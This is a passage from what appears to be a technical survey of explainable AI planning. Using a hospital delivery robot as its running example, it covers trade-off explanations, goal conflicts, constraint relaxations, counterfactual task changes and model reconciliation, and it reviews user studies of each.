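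With these savings, a simple search took 323 seconds on average to find its first full explanation. A search that began with simplifications that changed the original plan's actions least took 218 seconds. These averages cover only the tasks on which the searches succeeded, and the constraints were again random. At this speed, a system could show the hypothetical plan first and supply the cause a few minutes later. (Asking what would change if a limit were looser is useful in its own right, and is the subject of "How can a system say what would change if a constraint were relaxed?")

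### Several objectives and uncertain outcomes

The hospital robot's round has one measure of quality, and its outcome is certain. A plan for crossing a busy building has to account for travel time, the risk of collisions and the disturbance the robot causes, and its outcome is uncertain because the robot might hit something. Planners often represent such tasks as Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which each action has several possible outcomes with known probabilities. The solution to an MDP is a policy. An operator would learn little from comparing two policies action by action, but she can compare their expected results.

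Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed a method for doing this. Their planner combines the objectives into one cost for taking action *a* in state *s*:

C(s, a) = Σ<sub>i</sub> k<sub>i</sub> QA<sub>i</sub>(s, a)

QA<sub>i</sub> is the expected amount of objective *i*, such as minutes or collisions, and the weight k<sub>i</sub> sets how much each unit counts. The planner finds the policy π\* with the lowest expected total cost.

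The system then takes each objective in turn and looks for a policy that does better on it. Let J<sub>i</sub>(π) be the expected total of objective *i* under policy π. The system chooses a worthwhile improvement δ<sub>i</sub> and solves a new problem:

minimise Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> k<sub>j</sub>J<sub>j</sub>(π) + k′<sub>i</sub>J<sub>i</sub>(π)

subject to J<sub>i</sub>(π) ≤ J<sub>i</sub>(π\*) − δ<sub>i</sub>.

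The constraint forces an improvement on objective *i*, and the rest of the formula keeps the damage to the other objectives as small as possible. The weight k′<sub>i</sub> is small, so objective *i* mainly breaks ties. The result is Pareto-optimal, which means no other policy improves one objective without making another worse.

The robot reports the result in a fixed sentence pattern. The explanation states how much the alternative would improve one objective, how much it would worsen the others, and that the robot decided the gain was not worth the loss. If no policy can improve an objective, the robot reports that the plan already achieves the best possible value for that objective.

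Suppose the hospital robot has three ways to reach a ward, and its planner counts each collision as equal to 20 minutes of travel.

| Route | Expected minutes | Expected collisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 10 | 0.10 | 12 |
| Waiting room | 6 | 0.60 | 18 |
| Basement | 14 | 0.05 | 15 |

The robot takes the main corridor. It explains that going through the waiting room would save 4 minutes but add 0.5 expected collisions, while going through the basement would avoid 0.05 expected collisions but take 4 minutes longer.

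The nurse can also infer the planner's priorities from these two comparisons. Since it rejected the waiting room and the basement, it must weight a collision as worse than 8 minutes of delay (4 / 0.5) but less bad than 80 minutes (4 / 0.05). If the nurse thinks a collision is worse than two hours' delay, she can tell that the robot's priorities differ from hers and that she should prefer the basement. Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether people can use such explanations to spot this kind of mismatch (see "Do explanations help people catch a bad plan?").

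The system needs to choose δ<sub>i</sub> carefully. If the required improvement is tiny, the alternative may be too similar to the chosen policy to reveal much about the trade-off. If it is too large, there may be no policy that achieves it. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore treat the target as a soft constraint. The alternative must still beat the chosen policy on objective *i*, but it can fall short of the target at a penalty. They do not specify how to set the target and the penalty, but suggest that an operator's question could set the target. For instance, the nurse could ask, "Why not a route that takes under 8 minutes?"

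They also exclude policies that choose at random, such as taking the lift 70% of the time and the ramp otherwise. Standard methods for solving constrained MDPs can produce such policies, but these policies are hard to describe and make less sense for a trip the robot will take only once.

Some objectives have no natural unit. An "expected intrusiveness of 3.4" would mean nothing to most people, so the system reports how many places the robot would pass through without disturbing anyone, and in how many it would be somewhat or very intrusive. The designer has to define these categories and everything else the system may mention, so an objective the designer left out, such as noise at night, can't appear in any explanation. Calling an alternative "not worth it" only restates the weights, so the nurse can learn roughly how the planner weighs collisions against minutes, but not why someone chose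 those weights.

### Partial plans, paths and teams

Other researchers have adapted the comparison with a foil to different kinds of planning. RADAR-X, a decision-support system that Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues presented in 2022, lets the operator describe part of the plan she expected. It then explains why the planner chose its own plan over one that includes that part. If she still isn't satisfied, it treats her foil as a clue to her unstated preferences and suggests revised plans. An operator who keeps proposing rounds that include the linen, for example, may know something about the ward that the task leaves out.

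Krarup and colleagues keep the task's rules and find the best plan that includes the foil. For a robot's path through a building, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni (2021), in *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, instead start with the foil, a path that the user expected, and work out how the map would have to change for that path to be the best one. The answer might be that the robot would have taken the ramp if the map did not mark it as slow. This identifies a cause directly, and a user who knows that the ramp has been resurfaced can see that the map is out of date.

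Users of robot teams may ask which robot does what, and in which order. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, study teams that have learned a joint policy by trial and error. A user describes a sequence of tasks, such as two robots moving a bed together before one of them delivers the medicine. The system translates the sequence into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, and checks whether the team could complete it under its current policy. If not, the system identifies what prevents the team from doing so. The check covers only the learned policy, so a sequence that fails it might still be possible under a different one.

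## How can a system say what would change if a constraint were relaxed?

A nurse who learns that taking the linen would mean leaving the samples may next ask what it would take to deliver all three loads. To answer her, the system has to relax a limit and plan again. Adding her request as a constraint isn't enough, because the new plan would still be limited to 10 units of battery.

While an added constraint can only remove plans, a looser limit can only add them. With a bigger battery, the robot can still carry out every earlier plan and perhaps some new ones, so the value of the best plan can rise or stay the same but never fall. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann (2022), in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations*, use this property to define a relaxation. A task T′ is a relaxed version of T if

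Plans(T) ⊆ Plans(T′),

from which it follows that V\*(T) ≤ V\*(T′). Making the linen compulsory shows what the nurse's request would cost within the present limits. Enlarging the battery shows what the limits themselves cost.

A weak planner is also less of a problem when a constraint is relaxed than when one is added. If the planner returns a worse plan for the bigger battery, the system can keep the old plan, which is still valid. It can't do that after adding a constraint that the old plan breaks.

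### Conflicts and corrections

Before relaxing a constraint, it helps to know which goals conflict. A minimal conflict is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although every smaller subset is achievable. With 10 units of battery, the hospital task's only minimal conflict is the set of all three deliveries. A minimal correction is a set of goals that the operator can drop to make the rest achievable, with none dropped unnecessarily. Here, any single delivery is a minimal correction.

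If the battery holds only 8 units, the medicine and the samples conflict, because together they need 9. The robot still can't make all three deliveries, but the three are no longer a minimal conflict, because the medicine and the samples already conflict without the linen. Dropping the linen would therefore not help, and the nurse has to drop the medicine or the samples.

| Battery | Minimal conflicts | Minimal corrections | Best round | Value |
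|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | medicine + samples; samples + linen | samples; medicine + linen | medicine, linen | 7 |
| 8 | medicine + samples | medicine; samples | medicine, linen | 7 |
| 9, 10 or 11 | all three | any one delivery | medicine, samples | 9 |
| 12 | none | none needed | all three | 11 |

Fouilhé and colleagues give the general rule that links the two middle columns. The minimal corrections are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts, where a hitting set contains at least one goal from every conflict. The operator must drop at least one goal from each conflict because no plan can achieve all the goals in a conflict. Once she has done so, the remaining goals contain no conflict, so some plan achieves them all.

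With 7 units, the samples belong to both conflicts, so dropping them alone resolves both. The nurse could instead drop the medicine and the linen, one from each conflict. This correction is larger but also minimal, because dropping only one of the two would leave a conflict in place.

These definitions ignore the value of the goals. With 7 units, dropping the samples loses 4 points and dropping the other two goals loses 7, but with different values, dropping the two could lose fewer points. If the values are known, the correction that loses the fewest points leaves exactly the goals of the best plan, and a planner can find it directly. Conflicts are most useful when nobody has settled the values. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) assigns no values to soft goals because it assumes that users' preferences are hard to elicit and don't fit a formula.

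### Finding the conflicts

A goal can be about how a plan unfolds as well as how it ends. Ward staff might want the medicine to arrive before the samples, or want the robot never to enter the kitchen. Researchers write such requirements in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTL<sub>f</sub>), which adds symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. With □ for "always", the kitchen rule becomes □¬at(robot, kitchen). The system adds facts to the task that record whether the requirement has been met, and makes meeting it a soft goal. It can then look for conflicts between temporal requirements and deliveries the same way it looks for conflicts between two deliveries.

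Testing every subset of the goals would mean solving a separate planning problem for each one. The algorithm that Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann build on, published in 2020, instead explores the states the robot can reach and records the largest sets of goals achieved together. It skips any part of the search that, by a safe estimate, can't add to this record. A set of goals is achievable only if it fits inside one of the sets recorded by the end of the search. The algorithm can therefore work upwards from small sets to find the minimal conflicts without any more planning. With 10 units of battery, the recorded sets are the three pairs of deliveries, and the delivery missing from each pair is a minimal correction.

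The number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals. Suppose a robot has 19 deliveries to make, each using one unit of battery, and the battery holds 9 units. Every set of 10 deliveries is then a minimal conflict, and there are 92,378 such sets. Most tasks have more structure than this. The main task in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues also had 19 goals, but only 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. In the user study by Eifler and colleagues, the package task had 15 goals and 37 conflicts, while the Mars rover task had 14 goals and 102 conflicts. The system computed all these conflicts in advance, so it had an answer ready for any question a participant might ask.

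### Choosing which conflicts to show

No operator will read through 224 conflicts, so the system uses her question to select the relevant ones. If she asks why the plan doesn't meet goal *p*, the method that Eifler and colleagues tested keeps only the conflicts made up of *p* and goals that the plan does meet. It then removes *p* from each conflict and presents the remaining goals. If the robot is carrying the medicine and the samples on 10 units and the nurse asks why it isn't delivering the linen, the system answers that adding the linen would mean giving up at least one of the other two deliveries.

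This answer holds for every possible plan. In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues contrast it with comparing the plan to a single alternative. That comparison shows the nurse everything the alternative loses, including losses that another plan might avoid. A conflict shows only what she must lose whichever plan she picks.

The selected list of answers may still be too long. Fouilhé and colleagues remove any answer that contains a smaller one. They note that systems often prefer the shortest answers or ask users to rank their goals. Short answers are easy to read but not always informative. Eifler and colleagues thought that people could easily spot and remember conflicts between two goals, so they built their test tasks mostly from conflicts among three or more.

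Fouilhé and colleagues also consider a single set of goals enough to answer any question. That is true of "Why isn't this goal met?", since one conflict proves that the plan can't include it. It can mislead someone who asks, "What if I insist?" Suppose the battery holds 7 units, the robot is carrying the medicine and the linen, and the nurse insists on the samples. The samples conflict with each of the other deliveries. If the system mentions only the medicine, she may drop it and then discover that the samples and the linen need 8 units. A correction doesn't have this problem, because it lists everything she has to give up. (For trials of conflict explanations, see "Do explanations help people understand a plan and choose a better one?")

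### The price of one more unit

Once the nurse knows that the three deliveries conflict, she may ask how much a better battery would help. With an 11th unit of battery capacity, the best round is still worth 9, and all three deliveries still conflict. With a 12th, the best round can include the linen, and its value rises to 11.

In linear programming, a standard method for allocating resources, the usual answer to such a question is a shadow price, the rate at which the best value rises as a limit is loosened. The method assumes that every quantity can vary continuously. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the share of delivery *i* that the robot makes, v<sub>i</sub> its value, c<sub>i</sub> its battery cost and *b* the size of the battery. The problem is then to

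maximise Σ v<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>

subject to Σ c<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> ≤ b and 0 ≤ x<sub>i</sub> ≤ 1.

The solution uses the battery first on the deliveries with the most value per unit. The medicine gives 1.25 points per unit, the samples 0.8 and the linen 0.67. With 10 units, the medicine and samples leave one unit over, which is enough for a third of the linen delivery. Each of the next two units covers another third, so the shadow price is 0.67 points per unit until the battery reaches 12 units, and zero after that.

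| Battery | Best value with whole deliveries | Best value if deliveries could be split |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 8.20 |
| 9 | 9 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.67 |
| 11 | 9 | 10.33 |
| 12 | 11 | 11.00 |
| 13 | 11 | 11.00 |

But the robot can't make a third of a trip, so the shadow price is wrong for every unit near the limit. The price is 0.67 points for both the 11th and 12th units, but the 11th adds nothing and the 12th adds 2 points. A hospital that relied on the price might pay for one extra unit and gain nothing. A hospital that tried one extra unit and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that the battery didn't matter. Similarly, going from 10 units to 9 loses no points, but going from 9 to 8 loses 2.

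With all-or-nothing choices, the operator needs to know the threshold, which here is 12 units. The fractional calculation can still rule out some improvements with little computation. Splitting deliveries only adds options, so the fractional result is an upper bound on what whole deliveries can achieve. With an 11-unit battery the bound is 10.33, so no planner could produce a round worth 11.

### Loosening budgets and deadlines

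When a user's constraints can't all hold, many interactive systems suggest dropping some of them. Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan (2022), in *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, consider this uninformative and propose changing the constraints instead. It is of little use to a nurse to learn that everything would fit if the round had no deadline, but she might well be able to get the deadline extended by ten minutes.

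For each minimal conflict, Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann compute the smallest relaxations of the task that remove it. The designer specifies in advance which relaxations to consider, such as every battery level up to a maximum or every longer version of a time window.

Unlike a battery, which has a single threshold, a time window may have several because it can open earlier or close later. In the paper's example, a Mars rover can upload data only between times 4 and 6, and it can't upload two particular samples then. The system explains that the window would have to either open 3 time units earlier or close 1 unit later. It leaves out a window from 3 to 7, which would also work, because closing at 7 is enough without opening earlier.

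Removing one conflict may expose another. If the hospital battery holds 8 units, adding a 9th removes the conflict between the medicine and the samples. The three deliveries together then form a minimal conflict, which lasts until the battery reaches 12 units. A nurse who wants everything delivered therefore needs to know that the battery must hold 12 units, and an answer of 9 would mislead her.

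Analysing each relaxed task from scratch would repeat a lot of work. A relaxed task keeps all the old plans, so any set of goals that was achievable before is still achievable. One of the paper's two algorithms carries these sets forward to the next task. The other also keeps the search and continues it from the points where the tighter limit stopped it.

Each algorithm had two hours per test case. On 160 cases with limited resources, the baseline finished 61, carrying the goals forward finished 81, and extending the search finished 52. On 408 cases with time windows, the figures were 205, 220 and 293. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann attribute the difference to the number of new states to search. A slightly longer window adds only a few possible starting times, whereas more fuel or power allows extra actions and many new orderings. Even the better algorithm for each type left about half the resource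 cases and over a quarter of the time-window cases unfinished, so a system can't yet be relied on to produce these explanations for large tasks.

For schedules, the size of a relaxation can vary continuously. Yu, Williams and colleagues observe that people often take on more than they can do and underestimate how long it will take (*Resolving Over-Constrained Temporal Problems with Uncertainty through Conflict-Directed Relaxation*, 2017). An earlier algorithm by Yu and Williams finds relaxations that disturb the original requirements as little as possible, according to the user's preferences (*Continuously Relaxing Over-Constrained Conditional Temporal Problems through Generalized Conflict Learning and Resolution*).

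Suppose the hospital robot must make two 15-minute trips, with a 15-minute stop at the pharmacy between them, and finish within 40 minutes. The plan takes 45 minutes, so the nurse could extend the deadline by 5 minutes, shorten the stop by 5, or do some of both. If she minds a late minute twice as much as a minute cut from the stop, she should shorten the stop. But if the pharmacist needs at least 12 minutes, the best relaxation is to cut 3 minutes from the stop and finish 2 minutes late. *Collaborative Diagnosis of Over-Subscribed Temporal Plans*, an MIT thesis, describes an advisory system called Uhura that works out such compromises with its user by weakening requirements instead of suspending them.

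These calculations assume that the trips take as long as expected. If a slow lift can turn a 15-minute trip into a 20-minute one, a relaxation based on 15 minutes may fail. *Resolving Uncontrollable Conditional Temporal Problems Using Continuous Relaxations* extends the method to durations that nobody controls. It finds relaxations under which the schedule can still work, sometimes by narrowing the range of durations the schedule must allow for. The nurse can rely on a narrower range only if someone can keep the trip within it, for example by reserving the lift.

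### When there is no plan at all

Sometimes a planner can't meet goals that aren't optional. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, worked on a household robot whose sensors often failed. If they missed an object on a table, for instance, the planner couldn't carry out an order involving it. The researchers wanted the robot to do more than report failure, so they defined an excuse as a small change to the starting situation that would make the task solvable. For example, the robot might report that it could tidy the kitchen if the door were unlocked.

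An excuse can change starting facts or add objects, but it can't give up a goal or make one true from the start. It is acceptable if every change in it is needed.

Some acceptable excuses are better than others. In the paper's main example, a robot has to enter room 1, but the door is locked and the key is in room 2. Room 2 is also locked, and its key is in room 1. "If door 1 were unlocked" is an acceptable excuse, but the robot could unlock that door itself if it had the key. Göbelbecker and colleagues therefore prefer an excuse that accounts for the locked door, such as the key being in the robot's room. They keep tracing causes back until they reach a fact that the robot couldn't change, or until the excuses form a cycle. "If door 2 were unlocked" and "if I had the key to room 2" form a cycle because either would let the robot bring about the other. The designer gives each type of change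 a weight, and the perfect excuse is the good excuse with the lowest total weight.

An ordinary planner can search for excuses if the task includes special actions that change the starting facts. The planner can use these actions only before the first normal action, and their high cost leads it to use as few as possible. Göbelbecker and colleagues tested this on standard tasks from which they had randomly deleted facts and objects. In all but one domain, a fast search usually found an excuse within seconds, though not always the one with the lowest cost. In one delivery task, the fast search found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in about a second, while a search for the lowest-cost excuse took 29 minutes and found one with a cost of 4.5.

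Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) object in *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* that a person may learn how to make a task solvable without seeing why it was unsolvable. Their system therefore looks for the obstacle. It starts from simplified versions of the task that leave out details the user may not know about, such as rough ground or energy use, and adds details back until the task becomes unsolvable. Leaving out a detail never rules out a plan, so a task that is unsolvable in simplified form is also unsolvable in full.

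The system then goes back to a slightly simpler version that still has solutions and extracts its landmarks, which are conditions that every plan must meet at some point. It checks them in order and reports the first one that is impossible once the missing detail is restored. A rover might explain that it can't reach the rock it has to sample because some paths are too rough to cross. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies the idea of unavoidable intermediate points to tasks that combine discrete choices with continuous quantities.

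In a survey with 39 valid responses, about 95% of participants preferred a concise explanation based on a landmark to a list of failed plans. In a second survey, with 60 valid responses, about 75% preferred an explanation that included the landmark to one that showed only how an example plan failed, and 44% wanted both. Participants were choosing between explanations in a written dialogue, so the results show which ones they preferred to read, not whether they understood the obstacle better.

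The method also can't determine how much a limit would need to change. In one test, a rover had 33 units of energy and eight goals. The system found that the user needed to know about energy, and it identified two goals the rover could not achieve. But leaving out the energy facts amounts to giving the rover unlimited energy, so the method can't determine how many more units would be enough. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann cite this gap as a reason for their own approach. They see a similar gap in a scheduling tool for the Mars 2020 rover, which lists the constraints that kept an activity out of the schedule but not how much each would have to change.

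### Changing the task to get the plan you want

An operator may have a particular course of action in mind and want to know what would make it possible. Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025), in *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, define this as a search for the smallest change to the task. The user describes a property ψ of the plan in LTL<sub>f</sub>, and the system looks for a changed task P′ that requires as few edits as possible:

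minimise the number of edits from P to P′

subject to some plan for P′ satisfying ψ.

In one example, a delivery company's truck is at the depot while its driver is at a coffee shop, with no way to walk between them. No plan exists, but changing only the driver's starting point to the depot makes the deliveries possible. If the user then wants the truck to visit the coffee shop before the butcher, she learns that no road leads that way and that the rule for driving would have to change.

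The user can also require every plan for P′ to satisfy ψ. For example, to make sure the truck ends every plan at the depot, the system can add the truck's return to the goals. This counterfactual change tightens the task instead of relaxing it, so the operator can't assume that her earlier plans still work.

In most of the cases that Gigante and colleagues studied, deciding whether a suitable change exists within a given number of edits is in the same complexity class as deciding whether a plan exists. The only case that may be harder is changing the conditions of actions so that every plan complies. These results concern the worst case, and the paper leaves efficient algorithms to future work.

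Minimizing the number of edits can also produce a useless suggestion. If the system can change the goals, it can make the delivery task solvable with one edit that counts the starting situation as a success. The plan would then be to do nothing. Each edit to an action's conditions allows or forbids the action in one complete state of the world, so removing a simple rule can count as a great many edits, while a single edit can create an exception too narrow for any company to write down. Gigante and colleagues deal with implausible changes by letting the designer add constraints, for example that the truck can't start in two places at once. The quality of the suggestions depends heavily on those constraints.

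### Can the operator make the change?

A suggestion helps only if someone can act on it, and a planning task usually doesn't record who can change what. The planner treats the hospital's battery limit like any other number. Suppose the battery actually holds 12 units and the limit of 10 comes from a rule that 2 must stay in reserve. The smallest relaxation that gets the linen delivered is to abolish the reserve. The calculation is correct, but a nurse waiting to send linen may find the suggestion hard to resist. The designer can prevent such suggestions by marking the rule as fixed or, in the method of Göbelbecker and colleagues, by setting a very high penalty for changing it.

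A number can also stand for several remedies. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann use a larger supply of a resource as a substitute for any reduction in its use, and say the two are almost equivalent if the action concerned appears only once in the plan. "Two more units" could therefore mean a new battery or a shorter route to the ward. The system should mention both, because the nurse may be able to arrange the route but not the battery.

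The system never suggests some remedies because the task does not include them. The obvious solution for the hospital may be a charging point halfway round, but the task has no action for recharging. Göbelbecker and colleagues do not change the set of actions because there are so many ways to do so. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, found that existing methods remove actions or alter their conditions and effects, but none creates a new action. They also found no planning research that alters actions to lower the cost of plans. The nurse may think of the charging point herself, and the system can test it once someone has added it to the task.

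The survey by Pozanco and colleagues also found no systematic way to compare different types of change. A system might calculate that delivering the linen needs two more units of battery, or that the nurse could drop the sample delivery. To decide which to recommend, it would also need the price of a battery, the harm done by late samples and how often the problem occurs. An operator may know these things, which is a good reason to show her several options with their consequences and let her choose.

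A constraint that nobody can relax may still change on its own. Pozanco and colleagues describe earlier work by Borrajo and Veloso in which the system identifies, before the plan starts, facts that would allow a better plan if they changed. It then monitors those facts and replans if one changes. A hospital robot could watch, without being asked, for a closed corridor to reopen.

In other cases the change has already happened, but the system's description of the task is out of date. When the household robot reports that it could tidy the kitchen if the door were unlocked, its owner may know that the door has been open all morning. She then only needs to correct the robot's information.

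## What if the operator and the system hold different pictures of the situation?

The household robot's owner knew about the open door, and the robot's information was out of date. Often the operator's information is out of date instead. A nurse who hasn't heard that the hospital lift broke down this morning will find the robot's round odd, even if it works well without the lift. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, note that an explanation in the robot's own terms may be useless to a non-expert whose model of the task is very different.

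Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, call such an explanation a soliloquy. They proposed that the system should instead correct the operator's picture until the plan looks best to her too. This is model reconciliation. (An operator who has the facts right and only wants to see an alternative needs the methods in "How can a system answer 'why this rather than that'?")

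### The lift and the corridor

Suppose the linen trip uses 3 units of battery because the lift is out of order, but would use 1 if the lift worked. The nurse thinks the lift works, so she expects the three deliveries to use 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 units. The battery holds exactly 10, so she thinks the robot should make all three. She also doesn't know that painters have closed the east corridor, but no delivery goes that way.

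To define an explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues break a planning task into single statements, such as "the lift works at the start" or "handing over a box requires the box to be on board". Let M<sub>S</sub> be the system's task, M<sub>O</sub> the operator's version of it, and D the set of statements that appear in one but not the other. An explanation E is a selection from D. It adds statements that the operator lacks and removes ones that the system's task does not contain. E is complete if the system's plan π is optimal in the corrected version:

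C(π, M<sub>O</sub> + E) = C\*(M<sub>O</sub> + E),

where C\* is the lowest cost of any valid plan. For the hospital robot, which maximises value within a battery limit, the condition is that no round has a higher value than π. Here D contains two corrections, one about the lift and one about the corridor. Once the nurse knows about the lift, she can work out that all three deliveries need 12 units, and medicine and samples become the best round in her picture as well.

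The definition assumes that the operator does work it out. Chakraborti and colleagues treat her as a planner as capable as the system, so she needs only the right facts. The definition also assumes that the system has an optimal plan to explain, but Sarwar doubts that explanations need optimal plans in general.

### Which corrections to give

The 2017 paper compares four ways of choosing E.

| Explanation | Contents | What the nurse hears | Does the plan now look best to her? |
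|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | every difference | the lift is out of order; the corridor is closed | yes |
| Plan's own actions | differences about actions in the plan | nothing | no |
| Minimal complete | the fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | the lift is out of order | yes |
| Minimal monotonic | the fewest that make it optimal and keep it so whatever else she learns about the task | the lift is out of order | yes |

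The list restricted to the plan's own actions is empty because the plan consists of the medicine and sample trips, and the nurse is right about both. Her mistake is about a trip the robot isn't making. Sreedharan and colleagues mention that later user studies used a modified version of this type of explanation, which also covers a plan the operator might have expected. That version would cover the linen trip and therefore the lift.

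The explanations in the last two rows differ when an operator's errors cancel out. Suppose the nurse thinks that the lift works and that the battery holds only 9 units. She too would leave the linen behind, since 4 + 5 + 1 is more than 9, so the minimal complete explanation tells her nothing. But if she later reads "10 units" on the battery, the plan will look wrong to her. The minimal monotonic explanation avoids this by mentioning the lift at the start.

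Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the same problem with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. The tucking action does both, but the operator knows about neither requirement and wonders why the robot tucks its arm. Telling her that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to answer that question. If she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, however, she will think the plan lacks a step unless the explanation included a second correction, that tucking also lowers the torso.

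Several minimal explanations may have the same length, and the definition treats them as equally good. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value them differently, so a system needs some further basis for choosing. The task is easier if the operator names her foil, because the corrections then have to show only that the plan is at least as good as that foil, not that it beats every plan she could have thought of.

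### Searching through versions of the task

To find a minimal complete explanation, the program starts from the operator's version and tries one correction, then two, and so on. For each corrected version it computes the best plan, and it stops when the system's plan is at least as good as that one. With *n* differences there are up to 2<sup>n</sup> versions to check, and each requires solving a separate planning problem.

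The search for a minimal monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction, starting from the system's task and putting the operator's errors back in. It looks for the largest set of errors she can keep without the plan ever ceasing to be optimal. The explanation corrects the rest. If a group of errors makes the plan look wrong, the program skips every larger group containing it, since none of them can qualify. In tests with 10 differences, which give 1,024 possible versions of the task, the program had to expand only between 32 and 128.

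Chakraborti and colleagues tested the searches on standard planning tasks. They created the "human" version of each task by randomly deleting conditions and effects. In block-stacking tasks with 10 differences, the minimal complete explanations had 2 or 3 corrections and the monotonic ones had 3 to 5. In package-delivery tasks with 5 differences, both types needed 4 or 5 corrections, so almost nothing could be left out. Search time rose steeply with the number of differences. For one block-stacking task, it rose from 18 seconds with 3 differences to nearly two hours with 10.

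A faster search doesn't compute the best plan. It checks that the system's plan works in the operator's corrected picture, that either this plan looks better than before or the plan the operator expected fails, and that every action in the system's plan serves some purpose. These conditions don't guarantee that the plan is optimal. In two of the package-delivery tasks, the fast search returned 3 corrections, although the exact search had shown that at least 5 were needed, so an operator given those 3 could still have thought of a better plan.

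### Doing what the operator expects

Instead of correcting the operator, the system can choose a plan that already makes sense to her. Such a plan is called explicable. It has to work in the system's task, and its cost in the operator's version has to be close to the lowest cost there:

C(π, M<sub>O</sub>) ≈ C\*(M<sub>O</sub>).

If a new ramp has opened and the nurse hasn't heard of it, the robot can take the ramp and tell her about it, or take the old, longer route, which uses more battery but needs no explanation.

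Sometimes the second option doesn't exist. With the lift out of order, the robot can't make all three deliveries on 10 units, so no possible round will match what the nurse expects. An explicable plan also leaves her mistake uncorrected, because she sees the robot take the old route and goes on believing that there is no ramp. If the system is wrong about the ramp, she loses the chance to find that out too. She could have checked an explanation such as "I'm taking the ramp because it has opened."

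The two approaches can be combined. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a search-and-rescue robot whose best route makes sense to its commander only after she learns that one passage she believes clear is blocked and another she believes blocked is clear. The robot could avoid explaining by taking a third passage, but clearing the rubble there would take a lot of effort. A balanced plan needs a shorter explanation than the optimal plan and less effort than the explicable one.

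### Two studies with maps

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested these ideas on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, which has the same main title as the 2017 paper. Both studies used 12 maps of a building after a disaster. Rubble had blocked some paths, and the person outside had an outdated map.

In Study 1, participants gave the explanations. They saw the true map, a route through it and a teammate's faulty map. They then marked corrections on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the route worked and was the best available. Of the 22 people whose answers were counted, 12 received only these instructions, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other 10 were also told to use as little information as possible, and mostly produced minimal complete explanations.

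This shows that people can pick out the corrections that matter without any training in planning. It is weaker evidence that they naturally explain plans by correcting facts, since they were asked to mark a map. Most of the first group agreed that the corrections were necessary, but fewer thought them sufficient, and many participants added remarks in their own words. Some compared the route's cost with that of an alternative, as in the contrastive methods described earlier.

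In Study 2, 27 people played the commander. For each map, they saw the robot's plan and had to say whether it was optimal or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Skipping a map carried no penalty. The researchers warned of a 400-point penalty for approving a plan that could not be carried out. When participants asked for an explanation, they received one of three kinds at random: the full list of differences, the minimal complete set or the list for the plan's own actions. On some maps, the robot proposed an explicable or balanced plan instead of its optimal one.

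| Type of plan | Mean cost | Mean number of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 8.5 | 1 |
| Explicable | 16 | none |

Going by these averages, the first correction reduced plan cost by 7.5 units, and the next one and a half reduced it by another 3. A designer who considers giving the operator one more fact to be as undesirable as adding 5 units of plan cost would therefore choose the balanced plan. But not every map had a plan of each type, so the averages cover different sets of maps, and the differences in cost may partly reflect harder maps.

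A large majority of participants who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. Most also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Participants asked for explanations roughly as often for balanced plans as for optimal ones, and less often for explicable ones. They still asked in about a third of the explicable cases, where the plan was already the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of working out the best route unaided.

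The success rate is limited evidence because it covers only people who asked for an explanation, and no group did the task without access to explanations. After a full or minimal explanation of the robot's optimal plan, the right answer was also always "optimal", so participants could have scored perfectly by approving every such plan without thinking. The explanations limited to the plan's own actions are a better test, since on some maps they could show that the plan would work but not that it was optimal. Participants mostly got those right too, which suggests they were reasoning about the map.

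The set also contained no plan that was impossible to carry out, despite the threatened penalty. The study therefore can't show whether explanations help people reject a plan that will fail, and the trust that grew was in a robot that never proposed one. (Other experiments did include bad plans; see "Do explanations help people catch a bad plan?") Participants in Study 1 were students recruited through a department's mailing list, and those in Study 2 were aged 19 to 31. None of them had a building to search or other work to attend to. The counts are also inconsistent, because the paper bases the rates at which people asked for explanations on 382 cases that needed one and 65 others, a total of 447, but 27 people with 12 maps each make only 324.

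### Diagrams and text

Operators may not understand even the right correction if it is presented as a line of code. Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021), in *VizXP*, compared two ways of presenting the same kind of explanation. They gave 200 people online a faulty description of a package-delivery task. For half, the description omitted the rule that aeroplanes fly only between hubs, and for the rest it put the package in the wrong place. This gave the system an exact record of each person's error. Participants made a plan from the faulty description, received an explanation of the error, answered seven questions about it and tried to repair their plan.

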